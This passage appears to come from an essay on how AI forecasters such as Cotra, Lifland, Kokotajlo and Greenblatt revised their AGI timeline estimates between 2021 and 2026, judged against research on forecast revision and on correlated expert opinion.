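Cotra's single large move in 2022 isn't a fault in itself. She may have changed her mind gradually and published the result once, and Augenblick and Rabin show that their equation still holds when outsiders see only some of a person's forecasts. Most of her revision came from further thought, which is more awkward because the mathematics applies to a forecaster who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know. No real forecaster has done that, but one can still notice that further thought keeps moving their estimate the same way and allow for it in advance. Cotra had noticed this pattern by March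 2026, when she titled a post "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". The correction she made there to her time-horizon forecast now looks too large.

Lifland's medians are the clearest case of a long run of revisions in one direction. Between 2021 and April 2025, they went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. All five revisions moved the date earlier, even though passing time alone would have pushed it later. The revisions also shrank, from 10 and 12 years to 3, 3 and 1, as they would if each closed part of the remaining gap to some earlier date.

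Lifland's repeated shifts toward earlier dates could have been reasonable. AI did beat expectations several times in those years, and his 2022 distribution had a "fat right tail", which allows a median to fall a long way on evidence of fast progress without ever rising as far on evidence of slow progress. But one of his own explanations suggests that he under-reacted. According to the AI Futures Project, the drop to 2038 in January 2024 may have come partly from "further digesting" Cotra's revision, published seventeen months earlier. The run ended in July 2025, when he moved his median to 2033.

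Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2027 to December 2030 between January 2025 and January 2026, then back to mid-2029 in April 2026. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Good forecasters should sometimes reverse direction, but people who overreact to every new model do so too. The test can't distinguish between the two here because Kokotajlo mostly published medians over this period. He did revise every few months and explain why, a habit that was associated with accuracy in the tournament.

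### Was the lengthening of 2025 a mistake?

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved their forecasts later in the second half of 2025 and earlier again in the spring of 2026. The second move doesn't necessarily mean that the first was an error.

The reversal alone doesn't show this, because a later rise of this size is close to what a forecaster at 15% should expect. Someone who honestly gives an event a 15% chance may have as much as a 58% chance of raising that estimate to 26% at some point. If 58% of such forecasters reached 26%, and the event then happened for 26% of those and none of the others, it would happen for 15% of the whole group, as they had said.

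Whether the lengthening was justified depends on what each person had expected. Wiblin said GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend" even though the public thought it was a flop. Someone who had simply extrapolated that trend had no reason to lengthen their timeline when GPT-5 came out. Greenblatt, however, had given real weight to progress well above the trend. That progress hadn't happened by August, so he was right to lower its probability.

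Greenblatt based his revision on GPT-5, seven months of time-horizon data and the results of several other large training runs. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That would be a good objection if he had relied on GPT-5 alone. He also acknowledged that steady fast growth in 2025 made the trend more trustworthy, which should raise the probability of automation by 2033. He decided that the disappointments outweighed this and lowered the probability from 50% to 45%.

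His weakest step was to forecast a slowdown, with time horizons doubling every 170 days, when the doubling time so far in 2025 had been about 135 days. By April 2026, after he included the models from the end of 2025, his estimate of that year's doubling time had fallen to roughly three and a half months, or about 106 days.

Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 was sounder in one respect, because he was partly correcting errors in his model, and those corrections were right regardless of what happened next. He also cited METR's developer trial, which was weaker evidence about the future. He later moved to 2035 based on a new model that assumed small early speed-ups, an assumption that now looks doubtful.

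The wider shift toward longer timelines is harder to defend. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, Wiblin reported that people's forecasts in late 2025 had become longer than they were before reasoning models existed, even though AI had kept getting slightly more useful every month. Some lengthening was reasonable simply because time had passed without AGI, and people who had expected even faster progress could justify more. But anyone who moved later because a launch felt disappointing was probably giving too much weight to a weak signal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments, betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The same person could therefore underreact to several years of rapid progress and overreact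 to one product launch.

Wiblin later called the video that grew out of this work possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Opinion had already turned by the time it came out, after programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5. He noticed that nobody seemed to have solved continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. So forecasters who had pushed their estimates later because of those obstacles had been wrong about how much AI could do while they remained unsolved.

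### Forecasters who listen to one another

Some revisions had little to do with new evidence about AI. Lifland says his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 was at least partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had discounted such people's opinions as a product of self-selection. If that was a good reason to discount them, it still applied after he had met more of them. They could have given him new arguments, but he doesn't remember any that changed his mind.

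Deference is reasonable when the other person knows something you don't. In August 2025, the day after talking with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 and recommended Greenblatt's analysis. A year later, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he lengthened one of his main estimates because Lifland and Greenblatt had a "subjective sense" that coding uplift was growing more slowly. Their impression was useful information if it came from watching different engineers at work, but he was double-counting evidence if all three had mostly read the same surveys.

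The influence also runs in other directions. Lifland's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real jobs had persuaded Kokotajlo in February 2025, and Lifland had earlier credited both Kokotajlo and Cotra. In his November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Agreement among these four therefore does not amount to four independent judgments.

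A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Four people with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation among AGI forecasters, but shared data alone could make it high, since all four have relied on METR's time horizons. In November 2026, every forecaster in Kokotajlo's group thought AI would probably be able to replace human researchers during 2027. They had all read the same METR report on Anthropic and worked through its implications together, so their agreement adds little to the report itself.

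Deference hasn't made everyone agree. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians were three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart a year later. A reader pointed out that the ratio between their estimates of the time remaining had also been growing. Lifland replied that the ratio can mislead, since a forecaster who expects AGI tomorrow and one who expects it in ten days should act similarly. A colleague said the lasting gap was "increasingly causing me angst" and wanted the group to discuss it more. If they do, each could write down a forecast before and after the discussion, so readers could see how much of any new agreement came from talking to each other.
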